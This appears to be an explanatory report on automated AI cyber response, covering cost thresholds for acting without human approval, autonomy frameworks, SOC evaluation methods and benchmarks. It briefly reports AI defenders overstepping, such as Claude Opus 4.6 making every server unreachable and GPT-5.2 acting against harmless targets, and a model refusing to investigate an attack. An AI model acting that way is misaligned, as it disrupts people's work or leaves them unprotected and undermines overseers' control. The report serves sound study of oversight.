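*A Model-Based, Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Automated Cyber Response* (Booker and Musman, 2020) argues that some attacks move too fast for a person to approve each response (a human "in the loop"), and sometimes too fast even for a person who watches the software and can step in (a human "on the loop"). They argue that the software must then act alone, but people can still set its priorities beforehand. The paper predates LLMs and comes from MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government.

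Their software treats defence as planning under uncertainty. It can't detect the attacker's location directly, so it assigns a probability to each possible location and updates these probabilities with every sensor reading. It then simulates possible futures and picks the action with the best expected result, based on penalties that people have set.

In the smallest example, an attacker must pass through one of two intermediate machines to reach a target. The defender gains 10 points for each turn in which both targets are safe, loses 800 if the attacker takes one, and loses 30 for each intermediate machine it resets.

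Suppose an attacker who controls an intermediate machine is certain to take a target on the next turn. If we look only one turn ahead and ignore the 10 points, a reset is worthwhile when the chance that the attacker controls the machine exceeds 30 / 800, or about 4%. If the attacker moves on only one turn in ten, waiting a turn is a tenth as dangerous and the threshold rises to 37.5%.

The defender now also has a sensor that detects 90% of intrusions and gives a false alarm on 10% of turns. If the chance of an intruder starts at 2%, one alarm raises it to about 16% and a second raises it to about 62%. The defender should reset the machine after the first alarm if the attacker is fast, but wait for a second alarm if the attacker is slow.

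The best plans quickly become too complicated for a person in a hurry. Some of Booker and Musman's solutions for this four-machine network distinguish more than 100,000 situations. In a slightly larger example, an attacker uses a stolen password to reach a file server. The planner restores the server, but the attacker can come back. When the planner can also disable accounts, it disables the stolen one, which ends the attack.

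All of this took place in small simulations, with costs that the researchers admit they chose "somewhat arbitrarily", and the planner was given the attacker's strategy in advance. Booker and Musman say their system's performance is well characterised because the system chooses rationally, but a rational choice based on a wrong model of the network can still be a bad one. They also suggest, more modestly and more plausibly, that automated responses could "buy time" by limiting the damage while analysts work out what is happening.

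### The cost of waiting

The same reasoning gives a simple rule for a single action. For example, when a tool proposes isolating a machine and an analyst needs time to check whether it should, the rule depends on the probability p that the attack is real, the extra damage D that a real attack would do during the wait, and the harm W of isolating the machine wrongly.

Waiting has an expected cost of p × D. Acting at once has an expected cost of (1 − p) × W. The cost of a correct isolation drops out, because the analyst would order it anyway. Acting at once is cheaper when

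p × D > (1 − p) × W

which gives

p > W / (W + D).

If waiting for approval during a real attack would cost $40,000 and wrongly isolating a laptop would cost $20,000, the tool should isolate the laptop without approval when the probability of a real attack, p, is above 33%. For a hospital server that would cost $500,000 to isolate wrongly, with the same cost of delay, p has to be above 93%.

D depends on how long approval takes. The table assumes that a real attack does $2,000 of damage a minute, so the middle row matches the example above.

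| Time to get approval | Extra damage (D) | Threshold for the laptop | Threshold for the hospital server |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | $4,000 | 83% | 99% |
| 20 minutes | $40,000 | 33% | 93% |
| 5 hours | $600,000 | 3% | 45% |

The case for letting software act alone is much stronger in a SOC with nobody on duty at night than in one where an analyst answers within two minutes. An organisation can also reduce D without AI. At DIVD, dividing the network into separate zones kept the attacker from getting further.

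Damage rarely grows this steadily. If an intruder copies the only valuable file in four minutes, a five-hour wait may do little more harm than a 20-minute one. D includes only damage that the software could act fast enough to prevent, so an attack that finishes before the software can react is no reason to skip approval.

The rule requires strong evidence. In the earlier example of 10,000 alerts, about 4% of the alerts the tool flagged were attacks. Without approval, the tool could act on that probability to isolate a laptop only in the five-hour case, and could never isolate the hospital server.

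### Undoing a mistake

The cost of a mistake depends on how soon someone corrects it, although the rule treats W as fixed. Suppose the $500,000 comes from an outage that costs $2,500 a minute and lasts 200 minutes. If the tool isolates the server and calls an analyst, who reconnects it after 20 minutes, a wrong isolation costs only $50,000, and the threshold falls from 93% to 56%.

The analyst does the same 20-minute check whether the tool acts first or waits. The choice is whether the server stays connected or cut off in the meantime. If both kinds of harm build up steadily and reconnecting the server ends the outage completely, the length of the check cancels out:

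threshold = 2,500 / (2,500 + 2,000) = 56%.

This is the best argument for letting software act before getting approval, but it applies only to actions whose effects people can undo. An analyst can quickly reconnect a laptop or re-enable an account. She can't recover a disk the tool has wiped, and reconnecting a hospital server doesn't help a patient whose treatment came too late. Attackers can also do irreversible harm, such as leaking data, which favours acting quickly to stop them.

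### Repeated mistakes

When an AI tool misjudges a program, it may isolate every laptop running that program, whereas an analyst who makes the same mistake on one laptop isolates only that laptop. If each wrongly isolated laptop costs $20,000, isolating 500 costs $10 million, and probably more, because colleagues can't cover for each other when nobody's computer works.

A sensible precaution is to limit how many machines the tool may isolate per hour without approval. An attacker who learns what triggers an isolation could deliberately set it off to cause an outage, and the limit would make this harder. However, the tool would also reach the limit when responding to fast-spreading ransomware, so someone has to be available to raise it.

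### When the approver is wrong

The rule also assumes that the analyst always reaches the right answer. Suppose she wrongly approves a share f of the mistaken isolations and wrongly rejects a share m of the correct ones, and that each rejected attack does further damage L. The threshold becomes

p > (1 − f) × W / ((1 − f) × W + D + m × L).

In Bono's phishing trial, analysts agreed with 54% of the AI's wrong "malicious" verdicts and rejected 12% of its correct ones. If analysts made the same mistakes with the hospital server, and rejecting a correct verdict led to a further $1 million of damage, the threshold for acting without approval would fall from 93% to 59%. These rates are only an illustration, since people may be more careful with a hospital server than with an email. But approval by someone who mostly agrees with the tool still adds the full delay and removes only some of the mistakes.

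### Levels of autonomy

Published schemes usually assign a level of autonomy to a kind of task instead of calculating a threshold for each case. For example, *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) adapts the levels used for self-driving cars.

| Level | What the software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Takes no part in decisions or responses | Review logs and respond by hand |
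| 1 | Ranks alerts and recommends actions | Decide and act |
| 2 | Prepares a response, such as isolating a critical server | Approve or reject it |
| 3 | Removes phishing emails, blocks addresses and isolates infected computers | Supervise, and take over uncertain or unfamiliar cases |
| 4 | Contains ransomware, starts the recovery and updates its own detection models | Audit the results and set policy |

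They calculate autonomy, from 0 to 1, as

A = 1 − (λ₁ × complexity + λ₂ × risk) × (1 − trust)

where λ₁ and λ₂ are weights. Take a simple but very risky action such as isolating the hospital server, with complexity at 0.2, risk at 1 and both weights at 0.5. If trust is 0.5, autonomy is 0.7, which is already Level 3. If trust is 0.9, autonomy is 0.94, or Level 4. With complete trust, the formula gives full autonomy however great the risk.

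That is hard to reconcile with the framework's own text, which requires human oversight of decisions to take down a service or contain a threat across the whole enterprise. A fixed list of actions that always need approval would enforce that oversight better than the formula does. The formula also has no term for reversibility or for the harm delay could cause. Trust depends partly on how well the tool explains itself, so a tool could be given more autonomy because its explanations improved, even if its decisions did not.

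Mohsin and colleagues summarise two other schemes. A²C, from a CSIRO team, chooses a mode for each alert. The software handles routine alerts itself, offers suggestions on others, and explores complex threats with an analyst. Tilbury and Flowerday's SOC Automation Matrix (2024) has four levels, and they recommend against full automation. Booker and Musman's planner has no levels, because the penalty assigned to each action determines when the software uses it. This is more flexible, but it makes the software's behaviour harder for an analyst to predict.

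The framework's trial took place in a simulated port with 55 virtual machines. An assistant called CyberAlly, built on an unspecified OpenAI GPT model, helped defenders against a team of human attackers. It first gave advice and later isolated computers and blocked addresses under supervision. The average response time fell from eight hours to 90 minutes, but the trial had no comparison group, so it is hard to say how much of the gain came from autonomy.

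Analysts had to reverse some "unintended blocks", but the paper doesn't give the number. In one scenario, CyberAlly also isolated the controllers of an automated train before recommending an inspection. These controllers managed the train's speed and unloading, so the operators of a real port would need to think carefully about who may authorise isolating them.

### Containment already in use

The automatic blocker at the US supercomputing centre is a useful test of the rule because Yang and colleagues published its mistakes. About three in five of the alerts it handled came from hostile activity. With p at 0.6, blocking at once is worthwhile if a wrong block does less than 1.5 times the damage of waiting (0.6 / 0.4). Waiting would usually have done little damage because most of the attacks would have failed anyway, but blocking a harmless scanner did little damage too. The same accuracy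 would be far too low for isolating the hospital server.

Commercial products go further. Darktrace's *To be xor not to be* promotes RESPOND, a product that can act against an attack without a person. Darktrace cites a Mandiant analysis in which more than half of ransomware compromises happened outside working hours, and argues that autonomous software can hold an attack back until staff begin repairs. This situation falls in the five-hour row of the table, where the case for autonomy is strongest. But Darktrace says that RESPOND "would have" prevented the incident it describes, which is not evidence of how often the product stops attacks or interrupts legitimate work.

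### Is human approval the bottleneck?

People who want more autonomy can point to cases where a decision took far longer than the attack. In August, CrowdStrike (2026) described an intruder who went from taking over an account to stealing data in under five minutes. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Helped Breach an Enterprise Network in Under 10 Hours* (2026) reports an intrusion that the security company Palo Alto Networks estimates would normally have taken people about two weeks. According to Unit 42, the company's research team, the AI agents assessed their results and changed their plans in real time. A defender who needs a meeting before each step will fall behind such an attacker. Ten hours is still ample time for a person to approve an isolation, if the alarm sounds early and someone answers it.

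Those who want to keep people in charge can cite how AI defenders have behaved. GPT-5.2 often acted against harmless targets in Barnes's simulations, and Claude Opus 4.6 made every server on a practice network unreachable in order to protect it. Newer models may be more careful, but a SOC would need to see that on its own network before removing the approval step. Practitioners also have doubts, and 63% reported significant shortcomings in the 2026 SANS survey. However, they were judging detection as well as response, so the figure doesn't show how many would object to automatic containment.

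There is a good case for letting AI act without waiting for approval when the action is reversible and affects only a single laptop or an ordinary user's account, especially at night. The main disagreement is about disruptive actions during a fast attack, such as cutting off a hospital server at 3 a.m. as ransomware spreads towards it. The server's owner could decide beforehand how strong the evidence must be before the tool acts and how long it should wait for an answer. This leaves the judgement with a person who has time to think, and is close to what Booker and Musman propose.

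Preferences set in advance can be out of date when the tool applies them. Isolating the payroll server may do almost no harm on most days but a great deal on payday, so a single figure for W would be wrong on payday, when it matters most. The SOC also needs a quick way to stop the tool. Columbus, citing a survey by VentureBeat's own research arm in October 2026, suggests timing how quickly a security team can shut down its own agents. If that takes an hour, a wrong isolation that the tool keeps repeating will last at least that long, and W should include the harm this causes.

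## What must be shown before a tool is trusted with costly decisions?

A rule for isolating a server without approval is only as reliable as the numbers the security operations centre (SOC) puts into it. Before a tool gets that authority, someone has to find out how often it is right, how much harm its mistakes do and whether people catch them. The safest way to learn this is in stages, giving the tool more authority only as the evidence improves.

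| Stage | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded incidents | Whether the tool finds evidence that investigators later confirmed | How it handles kinds of attack that nobody noticed |
| Simulation | How an attacker and a network respond to the tool's actions | Whether the real network would respond in the same way |
| Trials of analysts with the tool | Whether people decide better with it, including when it is wrong | How they behave after months of routine use |
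| Silent running beside a working SOC | How often it would raise false alarms or isolate the wrong machine | How people react to its verdicts, and most missed attacks |
| Limited use | The effects of real actions where mistakes are cheap | What would happen on critical systems |
| Continued checks | Whether performance changes as the model, network and attackers change | The miss rate for rare kinds of attack |

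Testing a tool on recorded incidents is the easiest way to start, but they are a biased sample. Companies record only the attacks that somebody noticed, so a tool could do well on every recorded incident and still miss the attacks that people miss. If an incident is public, the LLM's training data may also include the investigators' report.

In silent running, the tool receives live alerts and records what it would have done, while analysts work without seeing its output. *Governing AI-Assisted Security Operations* (De La Cruz, Sahay and Al Mamun, 2026) proposes a "shadow mode" in which analysts do use the tool's results, but the tool can only read data. Shadow mode is a good test of whether analysts find the tool useful, but a weaker test of accuracy, because an analyst who has seen the tool's verdict can no longer give an independent one. To test both, a SOC could run the tool silently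 for a month and then show analysts its results.

Neither version can fully test containment. Suppose the tool would have isolated a file server at 3:12 and the analysts isolated it at 3:40. The records show that the tool would have acted 28 minutes sooner, but not whether an intruder cut off at 3:12 would have given up or moved to another machine.

### Better measures than accuracy

Because attacks are rare, a tool that closes every alert can be 99.9% accurate. Ranking two useful tools by accuracy can also put the worse one first. In this invented example, each tool handles 10,000 alerts, of which 10 are attacks. As before, a false alarm costs $50 and a missed attack costs $50,000.

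| | Tool A | Tool B | Tool B with a lower threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts escalated | 209 | 25 | 209 |
| Attacks missed | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Accuracy | 97.99% | 99.75% | 97.97% |
| Cost of mistakes | $60,000 | $251,000 | about $110,000 |

At its original settings, Tool B is more accurate than Tool A, but its mistakes cost four times as much. That comparison is a little unfair because B sends analysts far fewer alerts. When both tools escalate 209 alerts, B misses two attacks and A misses one. Missed attacks at a workload the SOC can handle are therefore a better basis for comparison than accuracy.

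The calculated cost of a tool's mistakes depends on whose estimates are used. With the original settings, B would be the cheaper tool if a missed attack cost less than $2,250. An evaluation should therefore report results for several cost estimates and let the people who will bear the losses choose which estimate to use.

Speed also needs a careful definition. Average time per alert makes a tool look fast if it gives up quickly on difficult cases, and average time to a correct answer excludes those cases. If speed is measured as the share of attacks that people and the tool correctly escalate within, say, 15 minutes, slow answers and wrong answers both count as failures.

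The SOC should measure the harm from wrong containment as well as count the mistakes, because cutting off fifty laptops for ten minutes each may do less harm than cutting off one hospital server for three hours. It should record which services stopped, for how long, and how long it took someone to reverse the action. It should also report the worst case alongside the average, because a tool that repeats one mistake across the network can do most of its harm in a single night.

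Tests should also include cases in which the tool is deliberately wrong. Bono's phishing trial would have looked much more reassuring without the reversed verdicts. The results should also include refusals, because the SOC still has to deal with the intruder when a tool won't investigate an attack. Claude Opus 4.7 refused to investigate on one of the ten computers that Wang and colleagues tested in SecRespond.

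### How many attacks are enough?

With only ten attacks in the example, one extra miss could easily be bad luck. The arithmetic for a tool that misses nothing is simple. If its true miss rate is r, the chance that it catches all of n independent attacks is

(1 − r)ⁿ.

The largest miss rate that is still reasonably consistent with a perfect result is the one that makes this chance 5%. For small r, that is about 3 / n. Catching 100 attacks out of 100 therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate is below about 3%. Showing that it is below 1% takes about 300 attacks, and more if the tool misses any:

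| Attacks missed in the test | Attacks needed to show a miss rate below 10% | Attacks needed to show a miss rate below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 628 |

The team has to choose the number of attacks before it starts. If it keeps adding attacks until the result looks good enough, the 95% no longer holds.

Few organisations will see 300 real intrusions. The supercomputing centre that Yang and colleagues studied had eleven successful attacks over a period of years, and a tool that caught all eleven could still have a miss rate of up to 24%. Most of the 300 will therefore have to be simulated, and the result will apply only to attacks like the simulated ones. For example, testing a tool on 300 variations of a stolen-password attack would give little evidence of how well it catches an attack through a software supplier.

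Harmless alerts are much easier to collect, and the SOC needs far more of them. If a tool makes no wrong isolations in 300 harmless alerts, its true error rate could still be 1%, which would mean 100 wrong isolations a day in a SOC that receives 10,000 alerts daily. To show that it would make fewer than one a day, the tool would have to handle about 30,000 harmless alerts without a wrong isolation. This SOC could collect that many in three days of silent running, but it should run the test for longer because the same nightly backup may cause hundreds of nearly identical alerts.

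### Many alerts, few attacks

The same problem is more serious for attack alerts. If a tool recognises a password-guessing attack from its first alert, it will probably recognise the next hundred as well, so those hundred add almost no new information about its miss rate. A standard correction is

effective number of cases = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where n is the number of alerts, m is the number from each attack, and ρ is how closely the results for alerts from the same attack agree, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With 100 alerts from each of three attacks and ρ at 0.5, the 300 alerts are worth about six independent ones.

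ExCyTIn-Bench, the test in which LLM agents search a company's logs, shows how much a tool's estimated miss rate can depend on whether alerts or attacks are counted. Wu and colleagues simulated eight attacks, which by their figures produced 7,457 alerts, 2,770 of them in a single ransomware attack. If a tool escalated every alert, its miss rate would appear to be below 0.04% if the alerts were treated as independent. But a perfect score on eight attacks is consistent with a miss rate as high as 31%. ALERT-BENCH has the same weakness, because nearly all its attack alerts came from two kinds of web scanning in one campaign.

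### Checking the alerts that nobody sees

After deployment, a SOC still has to sample the alerts its tool closes, because it gets little other feedback on them.

Suppose a tool closes 100,000 alerts, 1,000 of which were close to its threshold for escalation. Analysts recheck half of these and 1% of the other 99,000. They find three attack alerts in the first group, which suggests the group contains about six. They find none among the 990 they check from the second group, which is consistent with a rate of up to 3 / 990, or about 300 attack alerts among the 99,000. At five minutes each, the checks take 124 hours.

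Random sampling can reveal that a tool is failing badly, but it can hardly show that the tool is excellent. Planted attacks help to provide the missing evidence, as does checking, for every confirmed intrusion, whether the tool had closed any of the related alerts. This check takes little extra work because the SOC has to investigate the intrusion anyway.

A change to the LLM can make earlier test results out of date, so a SOC should keep a set of test cases and rerun them before it accepts a new version. It should hide some of these cases from the people who tune the tool, because they may otherwise gradually fit the tool to the test.

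### What public benchmarks test

Public benchmarks can help a SOC decide which models to trial. Two of the best known for defensive work, CyberSOCEval and ExCyTIn-Bench, test different skills.

In *CyberSOCEval*, Deason, Bali and colleagues (2025) wrote 609 multiple-choice questions about malware and 588 about threat intelligence reports. They work at Meta, which makes LLMs, and CrowdStrike, which sells security products. For a malware question, the model reads a log of what a malicious program did in an isolated test machine, then must pick every correct answer from up to ten options. It gets no credit if it picks only three of four correct answers.

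The models, which included OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered 23% to 34% of the malware questions correctly. They scored 43% to 53% on the reports when given images of them, and generally 5 to 10 percentage points higher when given the text. Random guessing would score below 2% on either set. Models that reason at length before answering had less of an advantage here than in mathematics or coding.

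These scores predate GPT-5 and Claude 4, so they are a poor guide to current models. *CT0* (2026) reports a newer score of 20.3% on 478 of the malware questions, but that is for a base Qwen model, which is not a frontier model.

The malware scores have also changed without any change in the models. Cybersecurity News' *CyberSOCEval* gives the original range as 15% to 28%. Microsoft's security AI team then found a bug in the benchmark's code, and Deason and colleagues corrected the results in October 2025. A company that set a pass mark of 30% in September could have rejected a model because of a programming error.

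In ExCyTIn-Bench, an agent starts from one alert at a fictional company and has up to 25 steps to search for a particular fact, such as an account's identifier. A correct answer scores 1. A wrong answer can earn partial credit if it contains a fact that leads to the correct one. The last fact before the answer earns 0.4, the one before that earns 0.16, and so on.

Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest average in Wu and colleagues' tests, at 0.606, followed by GPT-5.1 at 0.582. GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 0.293. The tests gave partial credit, so 0.606 doesn't mean that Opus answered 61% of the questions correctly. Both leading models date from 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

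The questions all concern attacks, so the benchmark can't measure false alarms. The researchers also wrote the questions from the company's alerts. GPT-4o's score rose from 0.260 to 0.459 when it could search only the alerts, and fell to 0.213 when it had only the raw logs. The benchmark therefore mostly tests whether a model can follow evidence that other detection tools have already flagged.

Most of the researchers work for Microsoft, and Microsoft (2025) says its product teams can use the benchmark to compare models' performance and cost, which is a sensible use. Deason and colleagues likewise say people can use scores on their benchmark to compare models, but not to predict accuracy in a particular SOC.

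Even the comparison may not carry over to more open-ended work. The survey *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) describes CyberThreat-Eval, a study that followed a real threat intelligence team's workflow. LLMs were adequate at picking out relevant articles, worse at following leads, and worst at writing the report. None, including models of GPT-4's generation, met analysts' standards for working out who was behind a complex attack.

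### What a CAGE 4 score measures

Automated defenders have their own benchmarks, and a recent audit shows how hard the scores can be to interpret. In *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (November 2026), Rice, Park and Kwasinski of the Rochester Institute of Technology examined a later contest in the series that produced CAGE 2, the simulator Kitware used.

In CAGE 4, a team of five software agents defends a simulated company network for 500 turns. The team loses points when users can't work, when services become unreachable and when the attacker does damage, so the best scores are closest to zero. Two defenders, KEEP and H-MARL Expert, have become standard baselines because their developers released the code and trained neural networks. Neither is an LLM. The auditors reproduced both published scores closely, getting −191 for KEEP and −131 for H-MARL Expert.

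Much of the difference between those scores comes from a penalty that has little to do with how well each defender protects the network. The simulator deducts one point for every command to restore a machine, though the contest's reward tables don't list this penalty. It accounts for 41% of KEEP's losses and for about 40 of the 51 points between the two defenders in the auditors' paired tests.

A restoration takes five turns. If an agent receives another command in the meantime, the simulator ignores that command without giving an error, but still deducts points if it was a command to restore. KEEP and H-MARL avoid this by checking whether an agent is busy. When Rice and colleagues switched off H-MARL's check, it carried out the same actions in all 100 games but lost another 146 points per game.

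Scores also depend on luck. The contest's test program fixes the random events in the network but not the defender's random choices, which explain about 89% of the variation between KEEP's games. As a result, an average over 100 games has a standard error of about 6 points. The top two entries on the contest's leaderboard are less than 5 points apart, so if their scores vary as much as KEEP's, the leaderboard can't show which is better. Scores also vary between training runs. After repairing some faults in the training program, the auditors trained three copies of KEEP from scratch, which scored −317, −219 and −190.

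The ignored commands could also mislead anyone studying human oversight. The auditors wrote a simple supervisor program that could see where the attacker was and ordered restorations. Against an unusually destructive attacker, it seemed to help H-MARL very little, recovering 14% of the extra damage that this attacker caused, but only 36% of its commands had run. When it waited for agents to be free, it recovered 59% of the extra damage. With KEEP, it recovered 49% without waiting and 67% with waiting, so most of the apparent difference in how well the two defenders responded to supervision came from the simulator.

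Rice and colleagues then checked five published sets of comparisons, and none gave enough information to show that its scores were comparable:

- The contest's leaderboard gives one average per entry, with no measure of how much it varies.
- A paper on a defender called ACDZero reports that 71% of its recovery actions were correct, compared with 61% of KEEP's, but not what counts as correct. The auditors got 46% or 72% for the same KEEP restorations, depending on the definition.
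- A paper on HC-MARL compares a team of seven agents with teams of five. It also uses a weaker version of H-MARL, which scored −182. HC-MARL's own best result, −131.6, is slightly worse than the −129.5 published for H-MARL Expert.
- Trident, a system for attacking defenders, compares a retrained copy of KEEP with the released copy of H-MARL.
- A study of automated attackers by Shaikh and colleagues doesn't identify which copy of H-MARL it used, or report how much its results varied.

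The audit doesn't prove that any of these rankings is wrong. The gap between KEEP and H-MARL is too large to be due to chance, even if much of it comes from the penalty for restoring machines. The ignored commands don't affect Kitware's experiment, because every action in CAGE 2 takes a single turn.

The auditors ask anyone who publishes a score to state which copy of the defender they tested, how they sampled its actions, how much the results varied, what counted as success, which attacker they used, and whether they counted commands or completed actions. A SOC could ask a vendor the same questions. The question about the attacker is especially important because KEEP lost about six times as many points to the destructive attacker as to the standard one.

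### When experts don't agree on the answer

Deason and colleagues want to add a test of how models prioritise and respond to incidents, but they expect this to be difficult because the "correct" priority is subjective. A benchmark with one right answer per case can't capture disagreement between experts. Suppose that in each of 100 disputed cases, the same three of five experts would isolate the server and the other two would wait. A tool that always isolates would match the majority every time but never agree with the other two experts. Its average agreement with the five would be 60%, the highest any fixed answer could achieve.

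The evaluation should therefore keep each expert's judgement and reasons. If they still disagree after the researchers have filled any gaps in the experts' evidence, the evaluation shouldn't penalise the tool for failing to resolve the disagreement.

A fairer test is to give the tool one expert's priorities and check whether it makes the same choices as she does in cases not used to set it up. Her own consistency provides a benchmark. If she repeats only 85% of her choices when she sees the same cases a month later, a tool that matches her 85% of the time is doing about as well as can be expected. As with the alignment scores in DARPA's programme, a good match shows only that the tool reproduces her choices, not that they are right, so the evaluation also needs cases with known answers.

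Halder, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *SecLens*, tested models against different people's priorities in a related field, finding security flaws in program code. They work at Mattersec Labs and Kalmantic Labs. They gave 12 models 406 pieces of code, half of them flawed and half repaired, and measured up to 35 things, including missed flaws, false alarms, speed and cost. Each role's score is a weighted average:

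score = 100 × (sum of weight × result) / (sum of weights)

GPT-5.4 scored 76.7, an A, when the scoring was weighted for a head of engineering, who wants few false alarms and quick results. It scored 48.4, a D, when the scoring was weighted for a chief of security, who cares most about not missing serious flaws. Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder scored 76.3 and 45.2. The researchers set the weights themselves, using job descriptions, industry standards and practitioners' judgement, so a real security chief might grade the models differently.

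A weighted average also lets a tool's low price and speed make up for missed attacks. For example, a tool that scores 0.4 for catching attacks and 0.9 for speed gets 0.775 overall if speed has three times the weight. A SOC can prevent this by rejecting any tool that exceeds a maximum miss rate before calculating scores.

The final report should show the result for each set of priorities and how often the experts disagreed. It should also list every case in which the tool chose an option that no expert would accept, because these choices are likely to be mistakes whatever the priorities.

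### What official rules require

Official guidance recommends much of this in general terms but leaves organisations to set the numbers. NIST's 2025 guidance on incident response sets no maximum miss rate for AI tools. NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework covers governance, mapping how an organisation uses AI, and measuring and managing the risks. De La Cruz and colleagues argue that a SOC has to turn these aims into specific controls, such as read-only access, audit logs and approval for sensitive searches.

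The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, and those duties don't apply yet. They will cover some AI that protects the safety of critical infrastructure, but recital 55 excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity. An ordinary triage tool therefore probably won't be covered, though one that also monitors employees' behaviour and evaluates them as workers might be.

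Where the duties apply, article 14 requires a design that lets people override or stop the system and helps them stay aware of automation bias. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which the provider must declare. Neither article specifies how many of the system's mistakes its human overseers must catch, so a company could meet the wording without running a trial like Bono's.

Advice from national cyber agencies often addresses a problem other than decision quality. The 2023 guidelines on secure AI development from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, CISA and their partners are mainly about protecting an AI system from attack. That protection matters for a tool that can isolate servers, but it doesn't ensure that the tool makes good decisions.

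### A governance framework with pass marks

In May 2026, De La Cruz and colleagues at the University of the Cumberlands and the University of Illinois Springfield published a framework that comes closer to a testing plan. It is designed for AI that helps analysts search Microsoft's security logs. The AI can propose a search, but ordinary software checks it against the rules, limits the time period and number of results, and runs it with read-only access.

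| Stage | What the tool must show | What a pass supports |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | At least 95% of searches fit the database's structure, all have a time limit, and the software blocks every planted unsafe request | A controlled trial |
| Closed cases | It recovers the key evidence with fewer unsafe or irrelevant steps than the alternatives | Use as an aid to investigation |
| Simulated attacks with harmless decoys | It finds more attacks without too many false alarms | Usefulness where the answers are known |
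| Shadow mode | Analysts benefit, nobody gets round the rules, and costs stay within limits | Readiness for adoption |
| Limited production | It runs reliably within budget, with a complete audit trail | Use in that organisation |

At each stage, the framework compares the tool with analysts writing their own searches, with a library of approved searches and with an AI that has no checks on it. The library is a demanding comparison because it might provide most of the benefit at much less risk. The researchers also suggest removing safeguards one at a time to see whether each makes a difference. They have not yet tested the framework in a working SOC.

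Only the offline stage has percentages, and those need a sample size. If the software blocks all of 20 unsafe requests, it could still let through up to 14% of similar ones. The later stages refer to an "acceptable" or "unacceptable" result without setting a maximum number of missed attacks, so the SOC must set one.

The framework also leaves out the decisions that can do the most damage. De La Cruz and colleagues say that isolating devices, disabling accounts and deleting emails need separate governance, because a mistaken search does less harm than a mistaken response. A SOC could still use their conditions for stopping a project, which include excessive access rights, missing audit logs and no way to undo a deployment. The SOC can check for all three before the tool processes any live alerts.
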